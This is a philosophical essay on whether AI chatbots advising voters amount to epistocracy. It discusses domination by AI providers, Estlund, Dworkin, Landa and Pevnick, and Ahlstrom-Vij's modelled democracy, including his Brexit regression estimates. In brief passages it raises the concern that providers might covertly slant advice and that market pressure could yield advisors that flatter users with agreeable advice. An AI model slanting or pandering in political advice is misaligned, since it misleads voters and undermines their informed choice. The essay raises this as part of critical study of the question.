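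*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) contrasts "epistocratic" with democratic ways of choosing an AI system's values. It sorts objections to the epistocratic ways into two groups. Some concern consequences, such as worsening inequality or failing to serve the public good. Others concern value imposition or domination, which would be wrong whatever the consequences. This suggests that epistocracy could also enter an election with equal ballots through the model's training, when a small group decides what counts as a good outcome long before anyone asks the model about a candidate.

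Advice that someone requested and can ignore is hard to describe as imposed. That description fits AI systems that act rather than advise. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* warns that AI could become an authoritarian, centralising force that locks unacceptable values into institutions. One of its examples is road traffic, where an AI system could in practice control every vehicle. A voter can disregard a chatbot's advice, but a passenger in such a vehicle would have no way to disregard the system.

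The worry about domination is harder to dismiss. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, one person dominates another by having unchecked power to interfere with them, even without using it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Suppose a company's chatbot gives honest, even-handed advice to forty million voters. The company could still change that advice for all of them at once in an ordinary software update, and each user would see only their own conversation. If the ballot included a measure to regulate AI companies, voters would be relying on the company not to slant its advice.

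This argument applies to advisors. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* is Benjamin Lang's 2025 reply to the philosopher Queloz, who had objected that Lang's design for personal advisors neglected the danger that someone might use them to manipulate their users when power is unequal. Lang answers that his blueprint should rule out interference by third parties if people honour it. Someone worried about domination will object to relying on that condition, because users cannot make a provider honour the blueprint.

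Concentrated control of AI makes this worse. Adrien Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, sees the dominance of automated systems controlled by a few technology companies as a threat to collective decision-making. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview about AI and extreme concentrations of power, describes how AI could disrupt people's understanding of events, leaving them unaware that they are losing power. Voters who get their political information from a chatbot would also tend to rely on it for information about the company that made it.

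Dissatisfied users can switch chatbots, but this helps only if the alternatives differ, and the evidence on that is mixed. The models in the MIT experiment mostly leaned the same way, but Grok differed from the others in Barmettler's referendum tests. Switching also doesn't help people who don't use chatbots but still live under a government that other people's chatbots helped elect.

A better reply is to compare AI providers to press barons. Newspaper owners have long been able to sway large numbers of votes for their own purposes, and critics called this oligarchy or media power, not epistocracy. The same seems true of a provider that tilts its advice to suit its business, since neither the knowledgeable nor the experts whose papers went into the training data are ruling. The power of a few providers may be the most serious danger in this area, but it is a different danger from epistocracy.

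### If the advice is right

Suppose instead that the provider is honest, its power is under control, and its advice is correct. Many people would still think something had been lost, though they disagree about what.

One candidate is control over one's own beliefs. *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* argues that citizens can't exercise political agency without some control over how their political beliefs form. A citizen brainwashed by a regime lacks such agency even in a fair election with a secret ballot. The argument applies directly to advisors because advice influences beliefs. Bokszczanin and Kaczorowska, of the University of Warsaw, even call eroded voter autonomy, rather than distorted outcomes, the core democratic problem with algorithms.

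But asking for advice is itself a way of controlling what one believes. Mia Taylor, who pressed Claude for advice on her Los Angeles ballot, knew what she wanted and was nothing like a victim of brainwashing. A voter does lose control, however excellent the advice, if they think an advisor is reporting which candidate fits their views when it is reporting which candidate it considers good for them. So the argument from belief applies to trustees that pass for delegates, and has much less force against an advisor that is open about its role.

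Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali (2024) take a broader approach. They assess proposals to use language models in democratic processes, including AI representatives, which predict how a citizen would choose on questions that the citizen hasn't considered. They test these proposals against six values:

- Equality: citizens have equal standing in making the decisions that bind them.
- Authorisation: power over people rests on their own approval.
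- Participation: citizens take part themselves.
- Conciliation: people who disagree deeply have a fair way to settle the matter and live with the result.
- Transformation: taking part can change what citizens think and want.
- Collective intelligence: the process pools what many people know and so reaches better decisions.

Lazar and Manuali warn against automating parts of democracy that are valuable apart from their results, and against replacing the fair and transparent procedures that reconcile competing interests. An AI representative that votes for people does both. The citizen doesn't participate, and they haven't authorised the vote, because predicting what someone would choose isn't the same as getting their consent. If a friend correctly predicts that you would have lent them your car, they still don't have your permission to take it.

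Conciliation suffers because the losing side can recount ballots but can't recount predictions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes a similar case, arguing that voting, for all its crudeness, makes people's equality concrete and transparent. Nobody could verify that a language model had really treated everyone's input equally, and a model can't answer for its outputs as a responsible person can. (The paper considers the objection that people also give self-serving reasons for what they do.)

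Transformation is also lost if the system predicts citizens' future votes from their past opinions. Equality is at risk whenever the predictions are more accurate for some citizens than for others. An AI representative has the best chance of promoting collective intelligence, since it could take in far more information than any citizen has time for.

The result is quite different when the voter may ignore the advisor. The voter still marks the ballot, so authorisation survives. Officials count the ballots in the usual way, which preserves equality at the ballot box and most of what conciliation requires. Participation survives too, though it is minimal if the voter only spends two minutes copying a list. A conversation with an advisor may even help with transformation, as the *DeliberationBench* results suggest. Collective intelligence is the value most at risk, because a crowd that repeats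 one source's opinion knows little more than the source.

Lazar and Manuali's conclusion fits this pattern. They want language models kept well out of formal democratic decisions but see good uses for them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. Advice to voters belongs mostly on the informal side. They also accept that citizens' actual influence can never be equal, which makes their work harder to use in support of the argument from influence.

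Sean Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, looks for something that would be lost even if a perfect machine ruled. He defines epistocracy as rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions, so AI epistocracy is rule by an AI system that is more likely to make them than any human or group of humans. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to the AI version.

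It isn't hard to see how that could be so. A common complaint is that epistocracy sets some citizens above others, but under AI rule no citizen rules and all are equally powerless. The demographic objection holds that giving the knowledgeable more power favours some social groups. An AI system isn't a member of any group, so the simplest version of this objection, in which educated and wealthy people get more votes, has nothing to attach to. (The system's training could still tilt it toward some groups' views.)

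Donahue thinks the Collective Moral Achievement Objection does apply. He argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as distinct from the individuals in it, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. If one country abolished slavery after decades of campaigns and elections, while an infallible AI ruler abolished it overnight in another, the freed slaves would be equally free in both, but only the people who campaigned and voted would have done something admirable together.

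This objection to AI rule seems to identify a real loss, though perhaps not one large enough to decide the matter. Anyone enslaved during those decades of campaigning would surely have preferred an AI that ended slavery sooner. The objection is decisive only if a people's moral record matters more than the injustices that faster and better decisions would have prevented.

Donahue's objection concerns AI that rules. It is hard to extend to AI that advises because it is about the "opportunity" for moral achievement, which a people still has if it may ignore its advisors. One could reply that this opportunity belongs to the people as a whole, and that no individual can take it up alone. If nearly everyone else copies the chatbot's answer, one voter who thinks the question through can't make the result a collective achievement.

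That answer has some force, but people achieve things with help all the time. Climbers who hire a guide have still climbed the mountain. When a country's voters accept higher energy prices because an advisor explained what carbon emissions do, the country has understood a problem and agreed to bear a cost. It is much harder to give credit to voters who voted yes because an advisor said to, without finding out what the measure was for.

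## The case that equal votes make it something else

A voter who votes yes because an advisor said to may deserve little credit for the result, but nobody forced them to vote that way. Opponents of the substance view think this lack of force is what matters. Epistocracy gives the knowledgeable a right to have their judgment enforced, which an advisor lacks however good its judgment is and however many people follow it.

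### Knowing better and being in charge

The argument starts from Estlund's expert/boss fallacy, the inference from "I am right about what the law should be" to "I should rule." Estlund discussed it in a debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006) with the economist Bryan Caplan, who had argued that voters are systematically wrong about economics. The inference needs a further premise, perhaps that whoever knows best may make the laws and enforce them. Estlund tests that premise by replacing the economists with Catholics. If it were true, Catholics' right to rule everyone else would depend only on whether Catholicism is correct, and a powerful enough church would not have to convince anyone else that it was.

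In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. A doctor's greater knowledge of your illness is a good reason to listen, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from your consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its power needs some other justification. Estlund argues that expertise can't provide one because of his qualified acceptability requirement, which says that political power is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to all qualified (roughly, reasonable) points of view.

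The fallacy applies to experts who claim power because of their expertise. An AI voting advisor can recommend a yes vote but can't require one, so it has no power that needs justifying. A voter who takes its advice is like a patient who agrees to an operation. The analogy is imperfect, because the patient consents only to what happens to their own body, while a vote helps impose a law on everyone. But the people who lose a vote never had a right to approve the other side's reasons. Majority rule binds them equally whether an AI or a sermon persuaded the majority.

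Caplan objected that majorities boss people too. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), but added that some bosses are legitimate. He claimed only that "because I know best" doesn't make anyone a legitimate boss. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us".

The retort depends on majorities ruling by virtue of being a special group of people, and Estlund (2009) explains in *Reply to Commentators* why they don't. A law that gives the educated extra votes singles them out, and everyone else can ask "why them and not me?" A majority is just the people who happened to vote the same way. None of them has more votes than anyone on the losing side, so only the voting system itself needs a justification. The same is true of voters who follow a chatbot. Even if they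 won every election for twenty years, the law would not have ranked them, or their advisor, above anybody else. Estlund thinks a minority that keeps losing has a complaint only if the resulting laws treat it unjustly.

In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguishes impact from influence. A person's impact is the difference they can make by their own vote, while their influence includes the difference they make by leading others to vote as they do. Equal ballots guarantee equal impact, and Dworkin, like Estlund, sees no reason to want equal influence as well. He finds nothing wrong with some people having more influence because others consult them for their study and training. He objects to a Rockefeller's influence because it comes from an unjust share of wealth.

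An AI advisor's influence comes from both kinds of source: the work of the economists and doctors whose papers went into the training data, and the capital that lets a few companies build models and put them on everyone's phone. So the advisor doesn't fully pass Dworkin's test. Dworkin also doesn't think equal impact is enough for democracy, since a citizen whom the state has censored still has as much impact as everyone else. And he thinks self-respect requires people to ultimately act on convictions they have formed themselves, after whatever consultation they like, rather than "just bowing to what others think right for me". By that standard, a voter who copies the chatbot's list is at fault, but this involves no seizure of power.

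Equal votes may settle whether a system is an epistocracy without settling whether it is just. According to Estlund, in *One Person, at Least One Vote?*, even the liberal philosopher John Rawls treated "one person, one vote" as a presumption, and thought that extra votes for the wise could be just if they better protected the other liberties of those with fewer votes.

### Slates, endorsements and voter guides

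Voters have long taken advice. Someone who knows nothing else about a candidate can use the party label on the ballot to predict roughly what the candidate will do in office. Newspapers endorse candidates, unions send their members a slate, and civic groups publish voter guides. Some of these endorsers act like trustees. A union's slate, for example, reflects its leaders' view of what is good for the members, including those who would have voted differently. American bar associations rate candidates for judge specifically to give voters an expert opinion. Hardly anyone calls these practices epistocracy, and an AI advisor that does the same thing looks like another endorser.

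The comparison with a union's slate is weaker than it looks. A slate reaches the union's members, and employers can answer it with their own. Chatbots are built into apps that people already use for other things. Atkinson and Saproza consider this a great advantage, but the same reach makes any slant in the advice more consequential.

A newspaper also prints one endorsement for everybody, and the candidates it doesn't endorse can read it and reply. A chatbot's advice differs from user to user, and normally only the user sees it. Atkinson and Saproza expect earlier conversations to influence it as well. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents an economic model in which better-informed people receive more informative and less politically tilted advice. If real advisors work like that, the voters least able to notice a tilt will get the most tilted advice.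 Atkinson and Saproza's German data show no such pattern: Gemini's advice fell short of the best available party by about the same amount at every level of education and political interest. But Gemini saw only the voters' policy views and priorities, which gave it little basis for distinguishing well-informed voters from the rest.

Anyone can guess why a union favours a candidate. The reasons behind a voting advice application's recommendations are easier to trace than those behind a chatbot's, though a published method isn't necessarily neutral. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on data from Smartvote, the Swiss site, in which seemingly small choices about the questions, the weights and the measure of distance substantially changed the recommendations. Researchers could discover this because they could rerun the calculation with different settings. Atkinson and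 Saproza fear that, at worst, chatbots could nudge voters toward the "right" parties "under the guise of neutrality", whereas a union or a newspaper's editorial page doesn't present itself as neutral.

Consulting a rival chatbot may not help much. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* reports an experiment during Japan's February 2026 Lower House election in which five AI models, when given left-leaning views, recommended the Japanese Communist Party, largely because of the sources the models could access. A left-leaning voter who consulted a second of these models would probably have received the same recommendation.

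These differences weaken the usual reasons for tolerating an endorser's influence, which are that rivals can answer it and listeners can discount it, but they don't turn advice into command. If a bar association privately gave each voter a different rating of a judicial candidate, people would be right to object, but the association still wouldn't be appointing the judge.

### Competent rule with equal votes

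The political scientists Landa and Pevnick challenge both sides in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*. They define epistocracy without Brennan's condition that the regime must formally distribute power by competence. Elected officials have far more power than ordinary citizens, and between elections they can largely use it as they see fit. If good institutions make those officials unusually competent, a representative democracy is an epistocracy, even though every citizen has one vote. On this definition, equal votes can't prevent a system from being an epistocracy, though they can help make it a defensible one.

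Landa and Pevnick describe two ways this could happen. In what they call the treatment model, holding office makes people more competent. A legislator's vote is far more likely to be decisive than a citizen's, so the legislator has more reason to study the question (the pivotality effect). A legislator who wants to stay in office also has a reason to use that power for the voters' benefit (the accountability effect). Each effect needs the other. Landa and Pevnick expect that pivotality without accountability may be worse than having neither, because it tempts legislators to misuse their power. Accountability works poorly without pivotality because voters can only reward or punish outcomes, and it is hard to blame anyone for an outcome when thousands of people share responsibility for it.

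Voters need to know much less than officials for this to work. It is easier to see that the economy is doing badly than to know how to fix it. With a free press and open government, voters needn't look often, since officials who know anyone could easily check on them have a reason to behave.

In the selection model, repeated elections improve the choice of officials because voters keep those whose results are good and replace the others. Some replacements will be worse than their predecessors, but over time the mistakes should be fewer and smaller than the improvements.

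Landa and Pevnick argue that both models escape the standard objections to epistocracy. One objection is that reasonable people disagree about who is competent. But the pressures of office would improve any reasonably able person, so nobody has to agree beforehand on who the wise are, and voters who think they chose badly can replace an official with anyone from an open pool. The demographic objection loses much of its force because a bias among officials would show up in bad outcomes, and voters could then remove them. A mere change of rulers wouldn't be enough. Landa and Pevnick imagine an IQ test every four years, after which only the top tenth may vote. The rulers would rotate, but the system would be as objectionable as any other epistocracy. (They are describing well-designed democracies, and they concede that many real ones fall well short.)

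A trustee-style advisor shares some of these mechanisms. The strongest are choice and dismissal, since users can switch advisors without waiting four years or persuading a majority, though the people those users outvote can't dismiss the advisor. But people mostly choose a chatbot for other reasons, such as how well it writes code or explains homework. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* points out that no AI company has an interest in advertising its product as a political advisor, because the liability is obvious. A company that isn't competing to give political advice has less to fear from giving bad advice.

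Judging the advisor's record is much harder. Suppose it recommends a candidate for governor because her schools policy will bring benefits in fifteen years. She may lose, leaving no record to judge, or win and fail to get the policy through the legislature. Even if it passes, the benefits will arrive several elections later, and the user will never see what her opponent would have done. Voters face similar problems in judging a governor, but they at least know who the governor was. The advisors that look furthest ahead are the hardest to check, and the trustees in the MIT experiment scored benefits up to thirty years away.

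Users will therefore be inclined to judge an advisor by whether they like its advice. Landa and Pevnick discuss a version of this problem in politicians, who may pander to voters by doing what those voters wrongly believe will work. A provider that loses customers over unwelcome advice has a reason to make the advice more welcome, so market discipline may produce agreeable advisors more reliably than competent ones. An advisor changed in this way would no longer be a trustee.

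But the provider of a popular advisor does have a lot of pivotality. If users can't judge its record, it has pivotality with little accountability, the combination Landa and Pevnick warn against. This seems the best reason not to treat an advisor as just another competent representative.

Still, the advisor doesn't govern. Its users elect officials, and if the results are bad, voters can remove those officials at the next election no matter who recommended them. That check depends on voters judging the results for themselves, so it fails if they ask the same chatbot how the economy is doing and who is to blame.

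### Advice to an assembly

The philosopher Petr Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, defends a more controlled use of the same technology. He considers an assembly of several hundred elected members who must settle a complex problem, perhaps by drafting a regulation. They consult experts, deliberate and then take a majority vote. Špecián proposes replacing the human experts with language models and leaving the deliberation and vote entirely to the members.

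Members could question such an advisor at any hour, in ordinary language, and across disciplinary boundaries that human experts are reluctant to cross. Each could do so privately, which would keep their judgments more independent than if they had all sat through the same hearing. Špecián worries most that the model's builders would impose their values on the assembly under cover of technical advice. He relies on the assembly's procedures to limit this. Members who repeat the model's claims have to defend them in front of colleagues who disagree, which tends to expose factual errors and hidden value judgments. The vote then cancels out many of the errors that remain.

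As with voters at large, this works only if the members don't all use the same advisor or lean the same way. Špecián therefore suggests using several independent models, comparing their answers, and having models write dissenting opinions alongside the advice.

Špecián leaves general elections aside, and he thinks the risk of manipulation is greater there. Voters at home can consult an AI and then vote without having to argue with anyone in between, though some do argue with family, colleagues or canvassers. His argument shows how a body can rely heavily on machine advice and remain in charge of its decisions, but it holds for an electorate only to the extent that voters still argue with one another before they vote.

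### From information to replaced votes

An advisor could also take over more of the voting itself, step by step. Suppose a voter has to decide on a sales tax to pay for a new hospital.

1. The advisor supplies facts. It estimates what the tax would cost her and how much closer the nearest emergency room would be.
2. The advisor recommends a vote. It gives her the same facts and suggests voting yes.
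3. The advisor pre-fills her ballot. It marks a choice in every contest, and she looks the ballot over, signs the envelope and posts it.
4. The advisor votes under standing permission. She authorised it years ago, and it votes for her in every election unless she withdraws the permission.
5. The system's estimate replaces her vote. Nobody casts a ballot, and the state enacts whatever a model calculates that the citizens would choose, or should.

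The same calculation can be used at any of these stages. Fulay and colleagues show that when the MIT team asked its models for scores over thirty years, it also asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before each score. Someone who read that reasoning and then made up her own mind would be taking advice. If a government instead fed the scores into the formula and counted the result, her own opinion would have no effect.

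Defenders of the substance view say that advice becomes authority when an advisor makes a recommendation and enough people follow it without weighing the reasons, because the advisor's judgment is then deciding the election. If selecting facts also counted as authority because it can sway votes, every teacher and newspaper would have authority over voters, and the word would no longer identify anything objectionable.

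Those who stress equal votes can accept the pre-filled ballot as well. For much of the nineteenth century, American parties printed ballots that already listed their candidates, and voters could cross out any candidate they disliked. A ballot filled in by an app works much the same way. Ballots marked by a model would be different if the state sent them out, because people tend to keep defaults and Wodak's duty to treat citizens as equal coauthors applies to the state.

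Standing permission is likely to divide them. Consent gives the doctor the right to operate, and this voter has consented. She can take back the power she has lent, and she still has one vote like everyone else. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an overview of a handbook, includes AI-enabled vote delegation among the subjects it covers, so the idea isn't far-fetched. But she may not even know that an election is taking place, and general permission to vote for her is a weak basis for this particular vote on this hospital.

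The debating site Habermolt offers one model for such permission. Low and colleagues describe how people write their own input, agents act for them while they are away, and they can inspect and correct what the agents said. Because nobody can correct a secret ballot after the count, as a user can correct an opinion in a running debate, the permission would have to come with notice of each vote and time to object. Without those, authority over that ballot seems to have passed to the system.

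A trustee-style advisor has a further problem. Low and colleagues cite earlier work that requires an AI representative to reach the same collective outcome that the person would have reached, but a trustee is meant to depart from the person's own choice when it judges another to be better. The voter would need to have agreed specifically to this, knowing that the trustee might vote against her convictions while she was not paying attention.

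Once a model's estimate replaces the vote, the equal-votes defence no longer works. Citizens can no longer ignore the model, and the state enforces the result, so the model's power over them needs to be justified. Treating all citizens alike does not justify it, because, as Dworkin remarks, the private citizens of a totalitarian dictatorship also have equal political power, namely none. Donahue's objection about collective moral achievement applies here too, since the people have no decision left to make. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* finds illegitimate coercion a more promising charge against epistocratic AI than illegitimate authority, but notes that the charge depends on whether an AI system's values can really coerce its users. It is hard to see how they could when the system only recommends, but the state plainly coerces citizens when it enforces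 laws that the system has chosen.

Someone who thinks good advice serves what voters would want if they were well informed will judge it by whether the result matches the voter's own informed preferences, not by whether it has reached a stage where advice becomes authority. Modelled democracy, Ahlstrom-Vij's proposal to decide elections by an estimate of those preferences, could pass this test even though the estimate replaces the vote, while a mere recommendation could fail if it rested on the advisor's values instead of the voter's.

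## The case that the advisor serves voters' own informed preferences

The view that good advice leaves voters in charge depends on whether anyone can tell what a person would want if they were well informed. Political scientists have been estimating this for decades using surveys and a fairly simple statistical model, and Ahlstrom-Vij has built a theory of democracy on their method.

### How the estimate works

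Enlightened preferences are the political preferences that a person would probably have if they were well informed but otherwise unchanged. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, takes his way of estimating them from the political scientist Scott Althaus:

1. Survey people. Researchers ask them about their political preferences, record facts such as age, income, religion and region, and give them a short quiz on politics.
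2. Fit a logistic regression. This is a formula for the probability that someone will give a certain answer, based here on their quiz score and demographics.
3. Raise everyone's quiz score to the maximum.
4. Keep everything else about each person the same, and recalculate their probability.
5. Average the new probabilities. The result is the estimated support among a fully informed public. The difference between this and actual support is the information effect.

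If p is the probability of supporting a policy, k is the quiz score and x₁, x₂ and so on are the demographic facts, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bk + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

The survey data determine a, b and the c's. In an invented example, a nurse answers two of six questions correctly. Her demographic terms and a add up to −0.4, and b is 0.2. The right-hand side is then 0, which gives her a 50% chance of supporting the policy. If she had answered all six correctly, the right-hand side would be 0.8 and the chance would be 69%. No one finds out what the nurse got wrong, or tells her the right answers and asks her again.

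"Fully informed" therefore means a perfect score on a short quiz. American versions include questions about who holds certain offices or which party controls Congress. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people who know these things usually know a lot more about politics. He prefers this method to deliberative polls because he doubts that a few days of briefing and discussion can make someone well informed.

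The method compares people who know more with people who know less but are otherwise similar, rather than simply giving everyone the opinions of the best informed, who tend to be richer and better educated than average. The formula above has only one b, though, so knowledge moves everyone in the same direction. Caplan, writing on the economics site Econlib in 2008, notes that researchers can let the effect of knowledge differ between groups, since it might make the rich more favourable to markets and the poor more favourable to government.

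### How much knowledge changes

Althaus applied the method to American opinion surveys. On average, informed support for a policy differed from actual support by 6.5 percentage points, while the average shift for an individual was 12.8 points. The first figure is presumably smaller because some people moved toward a policy and others away from it. The informed public was less conservative than the actual public on social and environmental issues and more conservative about the limits of government. Caplan, a libertarian, observes that enlightened preferences are generally more libertarian than actual ones.

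The effects on elections are smaller. The political scientist Larry Bartels estimated that in the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, Democrats did almost two points better, and incumbents almost five points better, than they would have with fully informed voters. But the same candidate would have won each time. In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels puts the average gap at three points, which he calls "more than enough to swing a close election". Similar studies of countries with more parties suggest that the result would probably have changed in one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

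Ahlstrom-Vij thinks these studies understate the long-run effect because they take the candidates and parties as given. Parties that had to appeal to informed preferences would, over time, offer different policies.

### The 2016 referendum

Ahlstrom-Vij's own example is the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The British Election Study's 2017 survey asked people how they had voted and gave them six questions about politics. Ahlstrom-Vij dropped two of the questions as too easy and used the 1,467 respondents with complete data. Of these, 49.4% had voted Remain. The model estimated that support for Remain would have been 54.5% if everyone had the maximum knowledge score. Remain got 48.1% in the real referendum, so a shift of that size, 5.1 points, would have reversed the result.

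He then changed which factors the model holds fixed. Leaving out party identity and union membership raised the estimate to 55.7%. Putting them back and adding authoritarian attitudes, which he measured with questions on topics such as the death penalty, lowered it to 51.9%.

In *As We Like It*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023) reanalyzed the same survey using a model designed to isolate the causal effect of knowledge. They estimated informed support for Remain at 57.8% when holding party identity fixed and 58.7% when not.

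| Model | Held fixed besides demographics | Informed support for Remain | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahlstrom-Vij, main model | Party identity, union membership | 54.5% | 5.1 |
| Ahlstrom-Vij, demographics only | Nothing | 55.7% | 6.3 |
| Ahlstrom-Vij, authoritarian attitudes added | Party identity, union membership, authoritarian attitudes | 51.9% | 2.5 |
| Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, with party identity | Party identity | 57.8% | 9.7 |
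| Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, without party identity | Nothing | 58.7% | 10.6 |

(The first three increases are from the 49.4% in the sample, and the other two are from the real result.)

All five models estimate a shift toward Remain, which is some evidence that the direction is real, but the size of the shift is much less certain. Adding 2.5 points to the real result would give Remain 50.6%, a majority so thin that sampling error could easily account for it. Adding 10.6 points would make it a landslide. Every row uses the same voters, so the estimates differ because of the modeller's choices. The first three rows differ almost only in what the modeller holds fixed.

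Authoritarian attitudes make such a difference because people who have them were more likely to vote Leave and, it seems, scored lower on the quiz. If a model leaves these attitudes out, some of their effect will look like an effect of ignorance. Ahlstrom-Vij still leaves them out of his main model. Drawing on the political psychologist Karen Stenner, he argues that an authoritarian predisposition may be innate but that someone's environment affects whether it becomes active. Becoming informed early in life might keep it dormant, in which case controlling for the attitudes would hide part of the effect of knowledge.

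But then the "informed self" is a person with a different upbringing. A sixty-year-old might recognise herself in someone who has just learned the relevant facts, but not in someone who grew up without the attitudes she has held for forty years. The regression doesn't distinguish between the two, and an advisor that claims to speak for a voter's informed self should specify which one.

Party identity raises the same problem. In 2022 Ahlstrom-Vij included it to keep a central part of each voter's political self constant. A year later, he and Allen treated it as something that knowledge probably changes, so holding it fixed would distort the estimate. Here the choice changes the result by less than one point. It would matter more to a lifelong Labour voter who was told that she would be a Conservative if she were informed.

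Ahlstrom-Vij's solution is to average the results of all the reasonable models. That makes any single choice less important, but somebody still has to decide which models are reasonable.

### Whether the informed preferences are yours

Ahlstrom-Vij holds that a person's real political preferences are the ones they would have if they were informed. He imagines someone choosing between two economic policies that are identical except that one greatly reduces immigration. The person picks that one to help the economy, because they believe immigration is bad for it. In fact, immigration tends to be good for the economy. If they learned this, they would say the policy was not what they had really wanted.

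A critic could reply that the person did want the policy and simply changed their mind. Ahlstrom-Vij answers with his "argument from regret". If the critic were right, the person would now feel the same about their own past support as about anyone else's support for the same bad policy. But they feel worse about their own. He thinks this is because they let themselves down by acting against what they really preferred.

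A simpler explanation is that people feel responsible for what they have done. A man might vote for longer prison sentences because he wants criminals to suffer, and years later come to think that this was cruel. He may feel much worse about his own vote than about his neighbour's, even though he got what he wanted at the time. So this kind of regret doesn't show that a vote went against the voter's real preferences.

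The immigration example is persuasive even without the argument from regret, because the person always wanted a stronger economy and was only wrong about how to get it. The voter who wants cheaper groceries but favours a tariff on imported food may be making the same kind of mistake, and an advisor that points this out helps her get what she wants. But if she favours the tariff because she wants local farms to survive, she may already have accepted that food will cost more, in which case the advisor has no mistake to correct.

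The regression doesn't distinguish between these two voters. Ahlstrom-Vij's example works because he specifies what the person wants and which of their beliefs is false. The survey's quiz included questions on whether only taxpayers may vote in a general election and whether there are about 100 members of Parliament, but none about immigration and the economy. People who get such questions right may well know more about immigration too, but the model doesn't show which belief changed anyone's vote, or whether they would regret having acted on it.

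Telling people that their real preferences differ from what they say can also seem paternalistic. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that objections to paternalism are strongest when an action mainly affects the person who does it, as with wearing a seat belt or taking recreational drugs, but voting affects everyone. He wouldn't use models to decide whom people marry or what careers they choose, because those choices mainly affect the people who make them.

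That is a fair answer to the charge of paternalism, but harm to others is also Brennan's reason for keeping incompetent voters from power. Ahlstrom-Vij's position differs in claiming that the corrected preferences still belong to the voter, so his defense depends mostly on that claim. His reply also doesn't cover the trustees in the MIT experiment, which scored policies by how good they would be for the voter. Such advice is paternalistic in its aim, even if the voter asked for it.

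### Why Ahlstrom-Vij says it isn't epistocracy

In a modelled democracy, everyone would have a long interview instead of marking a ballot. Interviewers would ask about their political preferences and test their knowledge, and the model would turn the answers into a result. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that this is not epistocracy, because nobody loses the franchise and the government follows everybody's real preferences, including those of people who do badly on the knowledge test. If critics object that democracy requires voting and this isn't voting, he answers "so much the worse for 'democracy,' so understood". He regards voting as a means of getting governments to do what people want.

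Brennan calls nearly the same procedure the simulated oracle and counts it as a form of epistocracy. In the Los Angeles Times (2016), he argues that it escapes the demographic objection. López-Guerra (2021) agrees in *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery*, but points out that the procedure still depends on a test of voters' competence, which it uses to convert incompetent votes into competent ones instead of excluding them.

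The mathematics of the regression supports Brennan and López-Guerra. Suppose 300 voters with identical demographics take a two-question quiz. A hundred score 0, a hundred score 1 and a hundred score 2, and support for Remain in these groups is 40%, 50% and 60%. The regression puts informed support for Remain at 60%. If thirty of the people who scored 0 switch from Remain to Leave, knowledge appears to have a stronger effect, so the estimate rises to about 66% even though fewer people now support Remain.

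Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen's model would not have this problem here because it only separates people with perfect scores from everyone else, but then the thirty votes would make no difference.

Ahlstrom-Vij could reply that people's answers are just evidence of what they want, and that each person's estimated preference counts equally in the final average. The estimates do count equally, but someone has power over a result only if changing their answer can move it in the direction they want, and in this example the people who know least can't do that. So modelled democracy seems to give more political power to people judged more knowledgeable, which makes it a form of epistocracy even though everyone takes part.

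Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen propose a more modest use for the method, as a diagnostic tool. They argue that a large information effect should make politicians hesitate before claiming that a result reveals the will of the people. They also reject the charge of elitism, because privileged people tend to know more about politics and so are better at voting for what they really want. Taking everyone's vote at face value therefore already favours the privileged. This is a good reason to want better-informed voters, and accepting it doesn't require letting a model decide elections.

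### A voting advisor from 2019

Ahlstrom-Vij had already tried using the method to give advice. In August 2019, when a British general election looked possible, he offered UK voters an online tool that estimated how they would probably vote if they were informed. Cardiff University's *How to vote well* (2019) argues that voters owe it to other people and to themselves to vote that way, but that informing oneself takes a long time and may not work. The post presents the tool as an easier alternative and recommends taking its estimate into account when deciding how to vote.

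The 2019 tool is a direct forerunner of the trustee-style advisor. It predicted a vote from the user's demographic profile, because the user's opinions might come from ignorance. Ordinary voting advice applications, such as those that Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues studied during the 2024 UK general election, take the user's opinions as they are.

The drawback is that people with the same profile can want different things. Two sisters in the same town might be similar in age, income, education and religion, but one might care most about national sovereignty and the other about being free to work abroad. A demographic model would give them the same advice about the EU, however much they both know. A commenter on the Cardiff post made much the same objection, that the tool reduces a voter to a representative of the best-informed people in their group.

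Caplan argues that in an election, one only needs to know how knowledge would change the overall distribution of preferences, since everyone has to live with the same policy. But when people choose for themselves, the differences that a model treats as random error may just be individual tastes. Someone deciding how to vote is choosing for themselves, even though the election sets one policy for everyone. An estimate that is accurate for the electorate may therefore still be poor advice for either sister. The method works better for describing an electorate than for advising one voter, although advising one voter is the more acceptable use of it.

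### What a language model does differently

Unlike the 2019 tool, a chatbot can ask each sister what she cares about, give reasons she can check, and discuss a candidate who entered the race last week. In these respects, it is much better placed to find out what a particular voter would want if she were informed.

But the trustee prompts in the MIT experiment asked about the voter's welfare, not about what the voter would want if better informed. The experiment had no step in which the model identified a false belief, corrected it and asked what the voter would then prefer. Fulay and colleagues do mention an ideal similar to informed preferences in their background section, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had longer to think.

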